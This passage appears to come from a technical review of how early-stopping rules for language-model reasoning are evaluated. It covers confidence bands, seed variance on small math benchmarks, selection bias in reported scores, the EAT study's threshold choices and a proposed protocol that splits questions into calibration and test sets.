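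The band also applies only to the 100 listed questions. To extend it to new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo add a margin of √(ln(2*K*/α) / (2*m*)), where *K* is the number of budgets, *m* is the number of questions and α is the extra chance of error. With 64 budgets and α = 5%, the margin is 20 points for 100 questions and 3.1 points for about 4,000.

A common alternative is a bootstrap band, which repeatedly resamples the stored answers to each question. At a nominal 95% level, it missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%. This is weak evidence against the bootstrap, since a band with exactly 95% coverage would miss about 46 times. But these runs typically used more than twice as many answers as the paired audit, and the bootstrap may do worse with fewer. The paired audit's bands missed the true curve in none of 3,255 runs, so they are probably wider than they need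 to be.

The same method should work for the thresholds of a stopping rule, because a complete trace shows whether the answer would be right at each threshold.

### How far seeds and settings move a score

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores on small mathematics benchmarks change for reasons unrelated to the method under test. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the words a model samples. One more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 2.5 on AMC 2023, which has 40.

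They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points when a model answers 30 questions independently. In their later results, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on MATH-500.

Changing the temperature also moved average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes unlikely words from sampling, moved it by up to 8. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed the score by up to 8 points. Switching evaluation programs usually changed it by 1 to 2 points.

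A study that compares its stopping rule's accuracy with a published score for full reasoning could therefore find a gain or loss of several points that the rule did not cause. Replaying the rule on the same traces used to score full reasoning avoids most of this problem.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the average of ten runs has one of 1.5 points, but averaging doesn't make 30 questions more representative of new ones. They also recommend choosing the best temperature for each model. Researchers should do this on separate questions, because choosing it on the test questions adds another round of selection.

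When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, many of the reported gains disappeared. The developers of Open-RS, a set of small models trained with reinforcement learning, had reported gains of 10–15%, but in the retest the models were not significantly better than the original model. DeepScaleR still outperformed the original, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 compared with 28.7%.

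Later work found that selection also inflates scores on larger benchmarks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. Each half has fewer tasks than the full benchmark, so the inflation is larger than on a normal leaderboard.

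*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) retested a published early-stopping result using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The original paper reported that, at 60% of the compute, an entropy signal from the early part of the reasoning captured 76% of the accuracy gap that the signal shows over the whole trace. In the retest, this share ranged from −2% to 85% across eight combinations of model and benchmark. It was above 76% in one and at most 56% in the other seven. An operator could not have relied on the original figure, though these results don't prove that anyone tuned it on its test questions.

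### How the EAT study chose its thresholds

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) report in *EAT* that their stopping rule reduced token use by 12–22% on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without harming accuracy. After each paragraph of reasoning, the rule adds the end-of-reasoning marker and measures the entropy of the next token, which reflects the model's uncertainty about the start of its answer. The rule stops the reasoning when a running estimate of this entropy's variance falls below a threshold.

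Wang and colleagues tried 40 thresholds, from 1 down to 2⁻³⁹, and 40 fixed token budgets, from 250 to 10,000. They ran all of them on the benchmark questions and compared the two resulting curves. They don't describe separate calibration questions or say which threshold produced the 12–22% figure.

This is not enough to call the result test-set tuning, because the paper compares whole curves, and the fixed budgets had as many chances to score well by luck as the thresholds did. But the claim of a saving "without harming accuracy" rests on comparing particular points on the curves, and the paper doesn't show that anyone could have picked those points in advance. Choosing the threshold on half of MATH-500 and measuring the saving on the other half would test this.

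The choice of one parameter comes closer to test-set tuning. This parameter controls how quickly earlier values lose weight in the running estimate. Wang and colleagues compared five values of it on MATH-500, one of the two benchmarks behind the main result, and recommend about 0.2. They don't say whether they had settled on 0.2 before the comparison. Any bias from this choice is probably small, because the rule also worked well at neighbouring values.

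They also used only one trace per question, and AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. They sampled up to 128 answers at each possible stopping point, which gives a precise estimate of accuracy for that trace but doesn't show what would have happened with a different one.

For GPQA-Diamond, Wang and colleagues selected questions instead of thresholds. Their main plots include only questions on which at least 80% of the sampled answers were right at the end of the reasoning. On the full benchmark, they report, the rule was no more efficient than a fixed budget, partly because it often ran to the token cap on questions the model can't solve. An operator can't remove such questions beforehand, because that requires knowing the correct answers. The filter doesn't affect the 12–22% figure, which excludes GPQA-Diamond.

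### What "no loss of accuracy" can hide

Suppose a stopping rule changes the result on 25 of 500 questions. It gets 15 wrong that full reasoning gets right, and 10 right that full reasoning gets wrong. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point (5 questions), which many papers would call practically no loss.

Because both policies answer the same questions, only the changed results contribute to the uncertainty. With *b* questions lost and *c* gained among *n*, the standard error of the difference is

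√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*.

Here the standard error is √24.95 / 500, or 1.0 point, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 3 points. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.42), but a true loss of 3 points would be more than many operators could accept.

Ignoring the pairing, by treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, makes the interval much wider. If full reasoning is 80% accurate, the interval then runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 6.

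Showing that a rule loses less than 1 point of accuracy takes more questions than most benchmarks have. If the rule changes 5% of the results, with gains and losses equally likely, an interval of plus or minus 1 point requires about 1,900 questions. On a small benchmark, a rule that loses none of 30 questions could still have a true lost-correct risk as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

Selecting a threshold because it shows no loss makes this worse. A threshold that truly loses 3% of questions and gains 2%, as in the example, still has about an 18% chance of showing no drop in accuracy on 500 questions. Researchers who try several such thresholds and report the one that saves the most compute with "no loss" may well pick one that actually lowers accuracy.

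### A protocol for testing a stopping rule

These steps avoid most of the problems above:

1. Before running any comparisons, randomly divide the questions into three sets. Use the training questions to fit any classifier, the calibration questions to choose thresholds and the test questions to measure the result. Keep closely related questions in the same set.
2. Write down the signal, the checkpoints, the candidate thresholds, the token cap, the prompt, the sampling settings and the way of extracting answers. Also write down how the calibration results will determine the threshold.
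3. Choose the static budget on the same calibration questions and under the same error limit.
4. Run the chosen settings on the test questions once. Report how many questions the rule lost and gained, with a paired interval for the difference in accuracy.
5. Generate several traces per question. Average the difference between the two policies within each question first, then calculate the interval across questions.
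6. If a plot shows many thresholds, add a band that is valid for all of them at once, or state that the curve is only descriptive.

Sampling several traces per question reduces only part of the uncertainty. If half of the variance in the 500-question example comes from the choice of trace, four traces per question would lower the standard error from 1.0 to 0.8 points. Even unlimited traces would lower it only to 0.7, and reducing it further requires more questions.

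*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) chooses among five thresholds on the first 250 questions of MATH-500 and reports results on the last 250. For every model, accuracy on the test half was at least as high as with full reasoning. A random split would be safer because the questions may not be in arbitrary order. If stopping early changed the results on 5% of the 250 test questions, the interval for the difference in accuracy would be about plus or minus 3 points.

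Small benchmarks are hard to split into calibration and test questions. *LYNX* (2025) notes that AIME and AMC come without calibration questions, and that setting some aside would leave fewer for testing. Its stopping rule therefore uses one classifier trained on mathematics for all benchmarks. This keeps the test questions separate, but when a threshold chosen on one task is used on another, the error rate often exceeds the intended limit. AIME also has too few questions to certify a strict error limit with Learn-then-Test.

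To use every question for testing, researchers can split the questions in half, choose a threshold on each half, and test it on the other. The combined result measures how well the selection procedure works, not how well a single threshold does. Repeating the split many times, as Dong and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on the division. But 50 splits of the same questions are not 50 independent tests, and they can't show how the rule would do on a new set of questions.

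A larger calibration set allows a less cautious threshold but leaves fewer questions for measuring the result. When Dong and colleagues increased the calibration set from 30% to 70% of the questions, the average saving rose from 17.7% to 22.4% for the static budget and from 19.6% to 24.3% for the trained rule.

Bae's survey gives no totals, so it is unclear how many studies follow such a protocol. Sarkar and Baichoo followed much of it. They split the questions in half before any tuning, compared 26 versions of their audit on one half, and froze the best before evaluating it on the other. For each set of stored answers, they compared the chosen version with whichever of three competing methods needed the fewest answers on that set. Picking the competitor in hindsight favors the competing methods, but the paired audit still needed fewer answers on 175 of the 185 sets at a budget of 64.
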